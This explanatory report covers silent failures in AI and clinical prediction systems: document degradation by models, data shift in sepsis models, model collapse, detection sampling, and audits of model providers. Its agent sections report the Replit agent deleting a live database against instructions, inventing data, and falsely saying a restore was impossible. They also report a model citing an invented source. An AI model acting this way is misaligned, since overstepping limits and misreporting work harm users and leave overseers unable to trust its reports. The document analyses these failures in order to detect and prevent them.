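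Laban and colleagues had already described their tools as basic. In Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), they added that DELEGATE-52 is a stress test and does not measure whether users get what they want. They also wrote that current commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools. This is plausible, but they give no measurements to support it, and Microsoft sells such systems.

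The tested models are also no longer the newest. Models had been improving quickly before the test. The tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 were only 16 months apart, but GPT-4o kept 14.7 percent and GPT-5.4 kept 71.5 percent. Newer models may well lose less than the 25 percent lost by the best models of early 2026. However, the test conditions were milder than much real work. Many business documents are longer than 5,000 tokens, and people often give vague instructions and correct them later.

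A Hacker News participant argued that people would do even worse than models if they had to read a document and then reproduce all of it with changes. That may be true, but an office worker would normally open the file and change only the relevant lines.

### When a failed step becomes a plausible report

Agents can also hide a failure by producing a believable account of work that went wrong. Four of the 22 incidents that Wu documented were of this "fail-plausible" kind. One was the invented crisis at Hugging Face, and the other three happened in different ways:

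- A monitoring program's alert was still in the chat history when the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later. The model replied that it was following up the alert and told the user to give a system program access to the whole disk.
- A weekly review failed because the call to the model failed. A backup routine sent out leftover headings as if they were the review, and the status file recorded a successful model call anyway.
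- A daily digest announced that the user's project had released a new version to the public. The model had inferred this from a list of research papers and an internal version number, and it invented a source.

Wu thinks the models continued the text in front of them, as they were trained to do, and blames the system that gave them misleading text. This explanation fits the alert and the digest. The weekly review shows that a false report doesn't require a model, since an ordinary script produced it.

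Thousands of automated tests and 827 other checks were running on this system. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that the existing checks could not have fully prevented any of them, but that checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 from recurring. The first result is less surprising because Wu included only failures that had got past the existing checks. The figure of 13 is a judgement by the people who built the new checks. The list omits failures that nobody has noticed, and its frequencies can't be applied to other systems because they come from one personal assistant whose owner read its output unusually closely.

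Shah and colleagues analysed 385 faults from 40 open-source projects for building and running agents and sorted them into 34 types. The most common root cause, at 28.0 percent, was a mismatch between the form of data one component produced and the form another required. Changes in outside software that a project depended on caused a further 21.9 percent. They also found that weak error handling and sparse logs often hid the cause, which made simple programming mistakes hard to diagnose.

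The study does not show how often a model then turns such an error into a plausible story, because it drew on problems that developers had noticed and closed. Of the 385 faults, 234 came from frameworks and only 37 from finished applications.

### The Replit case

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an AI agent from Replit, whose service lets people create software by describing what they want, had deleted his application's live database. He had told it to make no changes without permission. He also said it had covered up bugs with invented data and false reports. The agent told him that he could not restore the database, but he tried the restore function himself and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would keep development databases separate from live ones.

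The deletion was easier to notice than the invented data, which made an unfinished application look as if it worked. The false statement about the restore function could have led Lemkin to give up on data he could still recover. Outsiders have to rely largely on his posts for the details. The agent's explanations of what it had done are weak evidence of why it did it, because the model generated them afterwards in the same way as its other answers.

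### Small edits instead of rewriting

The most direct way to protect the rest of a document is to keep the model from rewriting it. With a replace command, the model quotes the passage to be changed and supplies its replacement. An ordinary program then finds the passage, swaps it and leaves everything else unchanged. If the model misquotes the passage, the program can't find it and reports an error, so the mistake doesn't go unnoticed.

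This works for correcting a date or rewording a clause. It is less useful for sorting a list or splitting a ledger into several files, because almost every line moves. Laban and colleagues found that tasks which reorganise a whole document were slightly harder for GPT-5.2 than local changes. For such tasks, a model can write a short program that moves the lines without retyping them, but the program can also be wrong. A Hacker News participant described a model that wrote a tool to update the comment at the top of each source file. The tool also changed every line ending in the files.

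Laban and colleagues did not test replace commands separately, but some of their other experiments with GPT-5.4 show how the conditions of the work affect the damage after 20 interactions:

| Change in conditions | Content kept before | Content kept after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the basic tools | 71.5% | 68.3% |
| Leaving out irrelevant files | 71.5% | 77.8% |
| Shortening the document from 10,000 to 1,000 tokens | 59.9% | 91.4% |

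The figures for length come from only five kinds of document, each a list that the researchers could shorten without making it incoherent. The difference is still large, and users can easily act on it by giving the model only the chapter or table it has to change.

### Comparing versions and checking unchanged content

Programmers routinely use software that compares two versions of a file and shows every line that differs. Several Hacker News participants recommend the same for documents, with the user accepting or rejecting each change. If a user asked a model only for new prices in a contract, the comparison would also show her a changed notice period. She has to read every change, which is tedious when the model has also reworded half of the sentences, so the method works best for small edits.

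An automatic check can compare the parts of a document that should not have changed with the original. In IT Brew's *Microsoft says LLMs degrade documents during long workflows*, Shanti Greene of the AI company AnswerRocket recommends counting the words in documents that should not change. A word count can reveal a deleted paragraph, but not a change from 200 grams of butter to 800. This is a serious weakness with the better models, which mostly alter content instead of deleting it.

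A stricter check uses the structure of the document. Suppose a model has to sort a ledger with payments of 120, 80 and 50 euros, and the sorted version contains 120, 100 and 30. There are still three entries totalling 250 euros, so checks of the count and the total both pass. Comparing the full list of amounts, regardless of order, reveals the error. Laban and colleagues' scoring programs work on this principle. They take almost no compute to run, but someone has to write one for each type of document.

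Having another model compare the versions would be easier and may catch gross damage, but its approval is little evidence that every number is right. Laban and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4 on 9,851 documents that had been through an edit and its reversal. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.63 with the specialised scores, where 1 would mean perfect agreement on the ranking. Among documents about as long as the original, the correlation was only 0.47. Models used as judges also tended to overrate damaged documents because these still looked similar to the original.

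### Backups and independent checks of finished work

A backup limits the damage only if the agent can't change it and the user keeps it long enough to notice an error. It can also stop errors from accumulating. In the main experiment, every task started from the result of the previous one, so a mistake in the second round trip was still there in the tenth. Someone who needs ten extracts from the same ledger can start each one from the original, so an error in one can't reach the others. This doesn't work for a contract that goes through ten rounds of negotiation, because each version has to build on the last. The user can still save every version and compare the final one with the original.

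An agent's claim that it has finished its work needs evidence from outside the agent. If it reports that it has imported 5,000 customer records, a separate program can count the records in the database and compare a sample with the source file. If it reports that all tests have passed, the test software can rerun them where the agent can't edit the tests or the results. Such a check would have exposed the false status file in Wu's system, where the program recorded success without checking whether the model had answered.

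Instructions to the model can help, but less reliably. In one job that wrote daily analyses, Wu added rules that prohibited invented facts and required labels for strong and weak evidence. Unsupported claims of the kinds these rules targeted then fell by 53 to 92 percent. Wu compared only this one job before and after the change, so other improvements to the system may have contributed.

Checks can also fail silently. In Wu's system, 67 checks did nothing for months because the program that ran them looked for their code in the wrong field, found empty text and counted each check as passed. Wu discovered this by deliberately introducing an error that a new check should have caught and seeing the check still pass. A user can test a document comparison program the same way before relying on it, by changing one figure in a copy and seeing whether the program finds the change.

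## Loss of accuracy when the incoming data change

A model can become less accurate even when nobody has changed it and its software and hardware work correctly. This happens when incoming data no longer follow the patterns the model learned from past data. The best measurements of this come from hospitals, which record both what a model predicted and what later happened to the patient.

### What can shift

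A predictive model takes inputs *x*, such as a patient's age and test results, and estimates the probability of an outcome *y*, such as death within two weeks. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* defines distribution shift as a difference in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, P(*x*, *y*), between training and use. Any of three things can change:

- The inputs, P(*x*). A hospital starts admitting more patients from nursing homes, so the model meets many more frail people than it did in training.
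- How common each outcome is, P(*y*). In *Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections*, the share of infections that resisted all antibiotics fell from 75.7 percent in 2020–23 to 37.6 percent in 2024.
- The relation between them, P(*y* | *x*). A model that learned from COVID-19 patients before there was a vaccine would greatly overestimate the risk of death afterwards, as *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* points out.

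These changes often happen together. In the study of resistant infections, the model's AUC fell from 0.924 on the earlier data to 0.586 on the 2024 data. The AUC measures only how well the model ranks resistant infections above non-resistant ones, so a change in the proportion of resistant infections can't lower it by itself. Something else had probably changed too, although the 2024 test had only 60 cases.

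A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes can even reverse a model's ranking. *Predicting Call Abandonment in a Health Care Call Center* describes models that predict which callers will hang up. Models trained on calls from before the centre changed its staffing scored an AUC of only 0.32 to 0.38 on later calls, which is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### The same test with fewer ill people

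Suppose a test finds 80 percent of the people who have a disease and correctly clears 90 percent of those who don't. In a group of 1,000 people, the value of an alarm depends on how many are ill:

| | 10% are ill | 2% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 80/170 = 47% | 16/114 = 14% |

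If *p* is the share of people who are ill, the share of correct alarms is

0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*))

The test works as well as before, but a doctor who learned to trust it when the disease was common will be wrong about most of the people it flags now that the disease is rare.

### Faults in the data supply that look like shift

Data can change because of how they are recorded, even when the patients are the same. If a laboratory switches its blood-sugar reports from milligrams per decilitre to millimoles per litre, a normal value of 100 becomes 5.6. A model trained on the old units will process every healthy patient's result as dangerously low blood sugar.

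Missing fields cause trouble when software fills them with a default. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), Dutta, McMurry and colleagues tested a model whose software replaced missing oxygen data with "room air", meaning the patient needs no extra oxygen. This default is sensible as long as staff record oxygen for everyone who gets it. If a software update stopped those entries from reaching the model, patients on ventilators would appear to be breathing unaided.

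A feature can also mean something different in use than it did in training, which engineers call training–serving skew. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used old records to predict deaths at seven Toronto hospitals, and filled some gaps in the records with values measured later. A live system can't do that because the later values don't exist yet.

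In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google warned that models depend on data from other systems, which their owners may change without notice. Even correcting a miscalibrated signal can make a model less accurate if the model has adapted to the error.

*Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Breck et al., 2019) describes a bug that sets one feature to −1, an error code, for some requests. The model accepts −1 as a number and makes slightly worse predictions. The company then trains its next model on records of those requests, so the error persists even after the bug is fixed. The paper's remedy is a schema, which describes what each field may contain, and a program that checks every new batch of data against it.

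### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. More than half of American hospitals use Epic's medical record software. In 2018 the company released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, whereas Epic's documents gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67 percent. It raised an alert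 in 6,971 stays, and only 12 percent of those stays involved sepsis.

Epic replied that the researchers had set a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed (quoted in Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The argument about the threshold is weak, because a higher one would have reduced the false alarms but missed even more cases, and the AUC does not depend on any threshold. Catching the 183 patients would be a real benefit, but the model issued alerts in about 38 hospital stays for each of them.

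Changed data explain only part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition of little clinical value (University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Differences between patients matter too, since the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses (University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*).

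The pandemic brought a much more sudden shift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) found that the share of patients with a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9 percent three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21 percent three weeks after it. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about the alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020. The study did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been right, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations and their remaining patients were sicker.

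In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can train on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The table shows the model's results when each health system sets the threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

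| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold score | AUC | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

The second version beat the first at every site. However, a score of 30 would set off an alarm in Michigan but not at Emory, so a hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. At the Boston hospital group that Dutta and colleagues studied, the second version's AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they applied. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

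### Four unchanged models over two years

The sepsis studies mostly compare hospitals or versions. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) instead followed four models at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds.

He measured ranking, using the AUC, and calibration. A model is well calibrated if about 20 percent of the patients to whom it gives a 20 percent risk go on to have the outcome. The calibration slope should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

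| Model predicts | AUC before use | AUC, months 1–6 | AUC, later | Slope before use | Slope, months 1–6 | Slope, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| A diagnosis, from laboratory data | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Bad outcome, from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

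In the first two models, calibration worsened within months, while the ranking of patients by risk barely changed. Hospital staff act when a predicted risk crosses a fixed threshold, so poor calibration can affect their decisions. A hospital that tracked only the AUC, which measures ranking, would have noticed the problem late.

Changes in the patients' demographics explained little of the decline. The decline correlated much more strongly with missing and late inputs, such as recent vital signs or laboratory results that had not arrived when the model ran. These correlations come from one organisation, and outsiders can't check them because Kopanitsa does not name the systems. Dutta and colleagues, by contrast, detected no decline in the second Epic model over about six months.

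### Why a shift alarm need not mean lower accuracy

Software can test whether this month's inputs differ from the training data before the patients' outcomes are known. But a difference may leave accuracy unchanged or even improve it. For example, a model that is right for 95 percent of younger patients and 85 percent of older ones is right 90 percent of the time if the two groups are equally large. If younger patients come to make up 80 percent of the total, a shift detector will raise an alarm even though accuracy has risen to 93 percent.

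Real shifts have similarly mixed effects. When Subasri and colleagues moved a model from community to academic hospitals, its AUC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older and rose by 0.07 for younger ones, although another measure got worse for both. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* found that 15 of 37 adjusted associations between patients' characteristics and death had changed significantly over a decade. A model built on the earlier patients still ranked the later ones well by risk of death, because the changes partly cancelled out, but it overestimated their overall risk.

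Finding no significant change in the data does not show that a model is still accurate. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* reports no significant change in the six inputs or the outcome rate in a later group of patients, yet the calibration slope was only 0.58. With 152 patients, the tests could have missed a moderate shift in the inputs. Such tests would also miss a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, however many patients there were.

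### When a model's outputs become its training data

A model in use can change the records later used to train or test it. After a sepsis alert, a doctor may order blood cultures and antibiotics for a patient she would otherwise have only monitored. The usual research definition of sepsis counts these orders as signs of suspected infection, so the alert can help create the label that makes it look correct. The 2026 study of the second version of Epic's sepsis model acknowledges this risk, but the four health systems in the study recorded no more sepsis than before.

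If a sepsis alert prompts early treatment that prevents sepsis, the alert goes into the records as a false alarm. A model trained on those records learns to rate similar patients as low risk, and may stop raising alerts for them even though they need early treatment.

Language models face a version of this problem because the web now contains a lot of generated text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, fine-tuned the next model on text the first one generated, and repeated the process. The models got steadily worse, and rare content disappeared first.

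Chance alone can produce such a loss. Suppose 1 percent of documents are about a rare disease and a perfect model writes 100 new ones. The probability that none of them mentions the disease is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. If none does and the next model trains only on these 100 documents, the disease can't reappear in later output.

It can if the developers keep the original documents. Even in Shumailov and colleagues' own experiments, the decline was minor when 10 percent of the original data stayed in each round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), argue that people add generated text to existing collections and rarely replace them. In a simplified linear model, they compared the two cases after *n* rounds:

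replacing the data: error = *n* × (error of the first round)
adding to the data: error ≤ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²) × (error of the first round)

After ten rounds, the error is ten times as large in one case. In the other, it is at most 1.55 times as large, and it never exceeds 1.65 times however many rounds follow. Experiments with language and image models gave consistent results.

Dohmatob and colleagues object in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that even 1 percent generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The two results are compatible, since an error can stay bounded and still be higher than it would be with human text alone. Models therefore seem unlikely to decline endlessly if developers keep their older training data, but generated text may be less useful for training than the same amount of human writing.

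### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it can correct | Does it need recent outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Input checks | Wrong units, missing fields, impossible values | No |
| Recalibration | Risks that are generally too high, too low or too extreme | Usually |
| Retraining | A changed relation between inputs and outcome | Yes |
| Abstaining | Nothing, but it prevents some bad predictions | No |

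Input checks take the least effort and should come before the others, because retraining on blood-sugar values in mixed units would build the fault into the new model. They work immediately, whereas confirmed diagnoses for Kopanitsa's diagnostic model took two to eight weeks to arrive. A range check will not detect a change in what a value means if the value still looks normal.

Recalibration converts a model's old probabilities into new ones. If only the frequency of a disease has changed, from 10 to 2 percent, the correction is to multiply the odds by

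(0.02/0.98) / (0.10/0.90) = 0.184

A predicted risk of 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1, becomes about 16 percent. When the cause is unclear, developers fit a curve to recent outcomes instead. Both methods normally keep patients in the same order of risk, so recalibration can't repair a poor ranking. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three hospital models for ten years and recalibrated them whenever monitoring showed a need, twelve times in all. Calibration became stable in all three, but accuracy recovered in only one.

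Retraining can also improve the ranking. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated weekly retraining for a children's emergency department and found an average calibration error of 0.031, compared with 0.052 without retraining. The differences grow over longer periods. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) reports that after eight years, some suicide-risk models had an AUC over 17 percent lower than newly trained ones. A method designed for the worst case lost only about 5 percent, but its AUC was low from the start.

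A model can also withhold a prediction when its inputs are too incomplete or unfamiliar. Epic recommends ignoring its second model's scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those early scores vary too much. At the four health systems, this rule left 10 to 30 percent of sepsis patients without a usable prediction before they became septic. Withholding predictions is safe only if staff know that a missing score does not mean a low risk.

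## How failures that raise no alarm are detected

A hospital eventually learns which patients developed sepsis and can check a model's predictions against that. A company that runs a chatbot rarely finds out whether an answer was right, so its engineers have to look for other evidence that the model has become worse:

| Source of evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests, run continuously on live servers | Lower accuracy on questions with known answers | Faults that depend on a user's own data or history |
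| Comparison with a reference model | Changes in how the model answers, for better or worse | Faults that the reference shares |
| User complaints | Problems nobody thought of testing for | Errors that users believe |
| Human review of sampled answers | Subtle errors, if the reviewer knows the subject | Rare faults |
| Automated graders | Errors in far more answers than people could read | Errors the grader would make too |
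| Planted test cases | Whether the other detectors work | Faults unlike the planted ones |

Companies usually run fixed tests before a release, but a test that bypasses the live routing software can't detect requests going to the wrong server. For this reason, Anthropic promised after its 2025 faults to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. It also wrote new tests to distinguish working from broken software more reliably than its benchmarks had.

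Complaints helped Anthropic most when users described a specific change or sent an example. People reading the output also found most of the silent failures in Wu's personal-assistant system, but that system had one attentive user. A large service always gets some complaints, so its engineers have to decide whether an increase reflects a real problem.

### How many answers a test needs

Suppose a model answers 90 percent of questions correctly and a fault lowers this to 87 percent. Engineers compare answers from before and after. They want an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall (the test's power) and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies, the number of answers they need in each group is about

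*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constant 7.85 comes from the chosen power and false-alarm rate. Here *n* is 7.85 × 0.2031/0.0009, or about 1,770.

A fault that affects only some requests lowers average accuracy by less, and *n* is inversely proportional to the square of that drop. The table uses the shares of requests that Anthropic misrouted in August 2025, which were 0.8 percent at first and 16 percent at worst. The three-point loss is hypothetical, because Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were.

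| Requests affected | Average accuracy afterwards | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 87% | 1,770 |
| 16% | 89.52% | 62,600 |
| 0.8% | 89.976% | 24.6 million |

A benchmark with a few thousand questions would therefore probably have missed a loss of this size even in the worst hour.

### Pairing prompts and splitting by server

Engineers need fewer answers if they give both versions the same questions. Some questions are harder than others, and pairing removes this source of variation. Let *b* be the share of questions that only the old version gets right and *c* the share that only the new one gets right. Then

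*n* = 7.85 × [*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / (*b* − *c*)²

If *b* is 4 percent and *c* is 1 percent, accuracy still falls by three points, but the engineers need only about 430 questions. Pairing helps less when answers vary a lot at random. If the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, *b* would be 11.7 percent and *c* 8.7 percent, and they would need 1,770 again.

Splitting the answers by server helps even more with a fault like the misrouting. Answers from the unsuitable servers are no longer mixed with good ones, so the full three-point difference is visible, and 1,770 answers from each type of server are enough to detect it. With 0.8 percent of traffic going to the unsuitable servers, collecting 1,770 of their answers would take about 221,000 requests, but the engineers would have to grade only 3,540 answers in total. They could also send test questions directly to each server.

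The engineers may not know which split matters. If they try 20 unrelated ones, such as server type, region and software version, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. They can correct for this by limiting each comparison to a 0.25 percent chance of a false alarm, but this raises the number of answers needed to about 3,370 per group.

### Automated graders

Few companies could pay people to read tens of thousands of answers, so many use a language model as a grader. The grader's mistakes make a real difference in accuracy harder to detect. Suppose 90 percent of the old answers and 87 percent of the new ones are correct, and the grader passes 90 percent of correct answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. It would then pass 83 percent of the old answers and 80.9 percent of the new ones. To detect this smaller difference, the engineers would need about 5,260 answers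 in each group, instead of the 1,770 they would need with a grader that made no mistakes.

A larger sample can make up for the grader's random mistakes, but not for mistakes it shares with the model it grades. Both have probably learned from much of the same text, so the grader may accept a false date that the model produces. If the grader marks all the additional errors as correct, it passes 83 percent of answers both before and after the fault, and no sample is large enough to reveal the fault.

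This objection is convincing for false facts and missing details, but weaker for garbled text or a Thai word in an English answer, which a model can easily recognise. A company can reduce the overlap between the grader's errors and those of the model it checks by using another developer's model as the grader and giving it the source document or the known answer. The grader should also run on separate servers, because a fault in token selection could corrupt its verdicts as well. To find out what the grader misses, engineers can add answers with known errors to those it checks and count how many it catches.

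### Whether a provider serves the model it claims

Customers can check a provider by comparing its outputs with those of a reference model. Many companies sell access to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A provider could save money by rounding the parameters more coarsely or substituting a smaller model, and customers would still see only fluent text.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for such changes. The auditor collects about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from the provider, and the same number from a trusted copy of the model. A program compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where they have the same character. It then calculates

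distance = (average match among reference answers) + (average match among provider answers) − 2 × (average match between the groups)

If all three averages are 20, the distance is 0. If an answer from the provider matches one from the reference in only 15 positions on average, and the other two averages are still 20, the distance is 20 + 20 − 30 = 10. The auditor repeats the calculation with two sets of answers from the trusted copy to learn how large a distance chance alone can produce.

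In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of the published model, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. The paper discloses that Liang, one of Gao's colleagues on the study, is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the companies that passed every test.

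A service whose answers are distributed differently from another's is not necessarily worse. On programming tasks, the distance between two services' answer distributions explained only about 39 percent of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. The test also can't distinguish a deliberate cost-saving measure from a bug or an undisclosed setting.

The later paper *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could recognise special test questions and send only those to the model it claims to offer. Its test therefore uses ordinary prompts. It ranks each of the provider's answers among answers from a trusted copy of that model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

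Some model developers now provide their own checks. The Kimi Vendor Verifier, for instance, tests how other companies run one family of models, according to *Broken on Arrival* (2026). *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow" services that claim to offer well-known commercial models. At one of them, the supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini gave answers that differed statistically from the official ones on two benchmarks. According to the study, passing the test doesn't certify that a service is honest, because it covers only the sampled questions.

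Audits that compare text can wrongly flag honest providers for substituting a different model, because many providers add a system prompt or use their own randomness settings, which changes the text. *AgentProv* (2026) instead looks at which tools a model chooses in a set of situations. It detected the substitution in all 630 pairs of models it tested.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, kept to text but allowed for honest differences. For each answer, they calculate how improbable its tokens are under the claimed model, compared with what that model would normally write:

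*z* = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The surprise of a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the claimed model gives it. The software first finds the temperature at which the average *z* of all the answers is closest to zero, which removes most of the effect of a provider's settings. It then counts the answers with *z* above 3. To set the alarm threshold, the researchers ran the claimed model themselves in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. In one setting, the test raised an alarm if more than 7 of 200 answers had *z* above 3.

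The test wrongly flagged 26 ordinary providers in at most 6.9 percent of simulated audits. When a provider secretly answered a tenth of requests with another model, the test detected it with 200 requests at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 cases. After the researchers adapted the 2024 and 2025 tests to tolerate the same legitimate differences, neither detected a substitution of this size.

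However, *API-TAIL* always missed one substitute, the previous release of the same model running on its developer's own platform, when that release gave a tenth of the longer answers. In 79 to 99 percent of audits, it also flagged an honest provider that adds its own system prompt. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) found that how well an audit detects coarser rounding depends on the questions and the model.

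Customers can't run a trusted copy of a closed model such as Claude, but they can compare its answers over time. The most sensitive method uses the token probabilities that some services return with an answer. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) could detect a single step of fine-tuning this way. Only 23 percent of the services it could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned these probabilities.

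### Evaluation blindness

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) gives a general name to failures that measurements miss. A measurement has this blindness if its values look the same whether the system is healthy or failing, and no other signal reveals the difference. The blindness is incidental if a suitable monitor exists but nobody has installed it, and structural if no available signal could reveal the failure. The distinction is useful because a company can fix incidental blindness with methods it already knows.

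Bajaj collected 36 public incidents and classified 19 of them, or 53 percent, as silent, but those 19 include five failures of evaluation itself, which the paper treats as silent by definition. Without them, the share is 14 of 31, or 45 percent. The collection also misses failures that nobody discovered, because its incidents come from sources such as court records, regulatory filings and the press. It is supposed to cover language models, but its sources include the inquiry into Horizon, a British Post Office accounting system in use since 1999. A second person confirmed the category assigned to each of 20 incidents, but the paper reports no such check on which incidents were silent.

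That second person was Pandey, whose 2026 study Bajaj cites as evidence in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild*. According to Bajaj, the study found that no standard metric detected more than two of seven failure modes in agents, and that in one case accuracy stayed at 86 to 88 percent while the variety of outputs collapsed.

Neither finding was measured on a real system. The first comes from a table showing which metrics would detect which failures, and Pandey reports no experiment behind its entries. Even the best metric's two successes are only partial or delayed detections. The second comes from a simulation of five weeks in which Pandey held accuracy nearly constant and reduced the number of output categories from 20 to 3. The variety score is the number of categories divided by the number of outputs, so it had to fall from 20/100 to 3/100. Pandey's entropy measure, which is meant to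 give early warning, was slightly higher in the fourth week, with 8 categories, than in the healthy first week.

The simulation does illustrate a real limitation of accuracy, which is averaged over single answers and so can't show whether they have become repetitive. Pandey also reports that a recommendation system developed this problem and that a deliberate check of variety confirmed it after one or two weeks, but gives no data from the system. *ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) reports agents that deteriorated while outside measurements looked normal. That evidence is weak too, because it comes from one company's own system and a 15-day trial that recorded only two episodes of deterioration. Anthropic's and Wu's detailed incident reports are better evidence that such failures happen, although they can't show how common they are.

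### Canary releases and rollback

In a canary release, a company gives a change to a small share of users first. A fault then harms fewer people, and engineers can compare these users with everyone else. This works well for faults that are frequent and appear quickly. If a change lowers accuracy by three points for every user, engineers will probably detect the drop by comparing 1,770 graded answers from each group.

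A fault that affects 0.8 percent of requests is just as hard to find in the canary group as elsewhere. A canary trial also has to last long enough for the fault to appear. The Claude Code bug that deleted old reasoning appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a half-hour trial could not have revealed it. Some faults depend on how many requests a server processes together, and a lightly used canary server may never reach that number.

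Engineers can roll back a bad change (restore the previous version) without first understanding the fault. Anthropic rolled back the code behind its missing-token bug for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September 2025. It did the same for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the bug. It also rolled back the code for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it could not reproduce the bug there.

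A company can roll back a faulty AI system only if it has kept the earlier model, settings, system prompt and serving software, and knows which versions ran together. A rollback doesn't repair documents the faulty version has already damaged.

### Logs and privacy

To trace a bad answer, engineers need to know which model version, server, settings and system prompt produced it. A log of these details, which contains none of the conversation, lets them group answers by server or version and check whether complaints began with a particular change. Anthropic had no clear way to make that check in 2025.

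A good incident record covers more than the immediate cause. Wu recorded what triggered each failure, what spread it and what hid it. He argues that reports on AI agents should also state how long a failure went unnoticed and who noticed it, because this shows which detectors are missing.

To reproduce a fault, engineers often need the user's prompt, and to replay the run exactly they also need the random choices made during it. But a prompt can contain a diagnosis or a trade secret, and a large store of prompts can itself leak. In 2025 Anthropic's privacy rules protected users but also kept engineers from seeing examples they needed.

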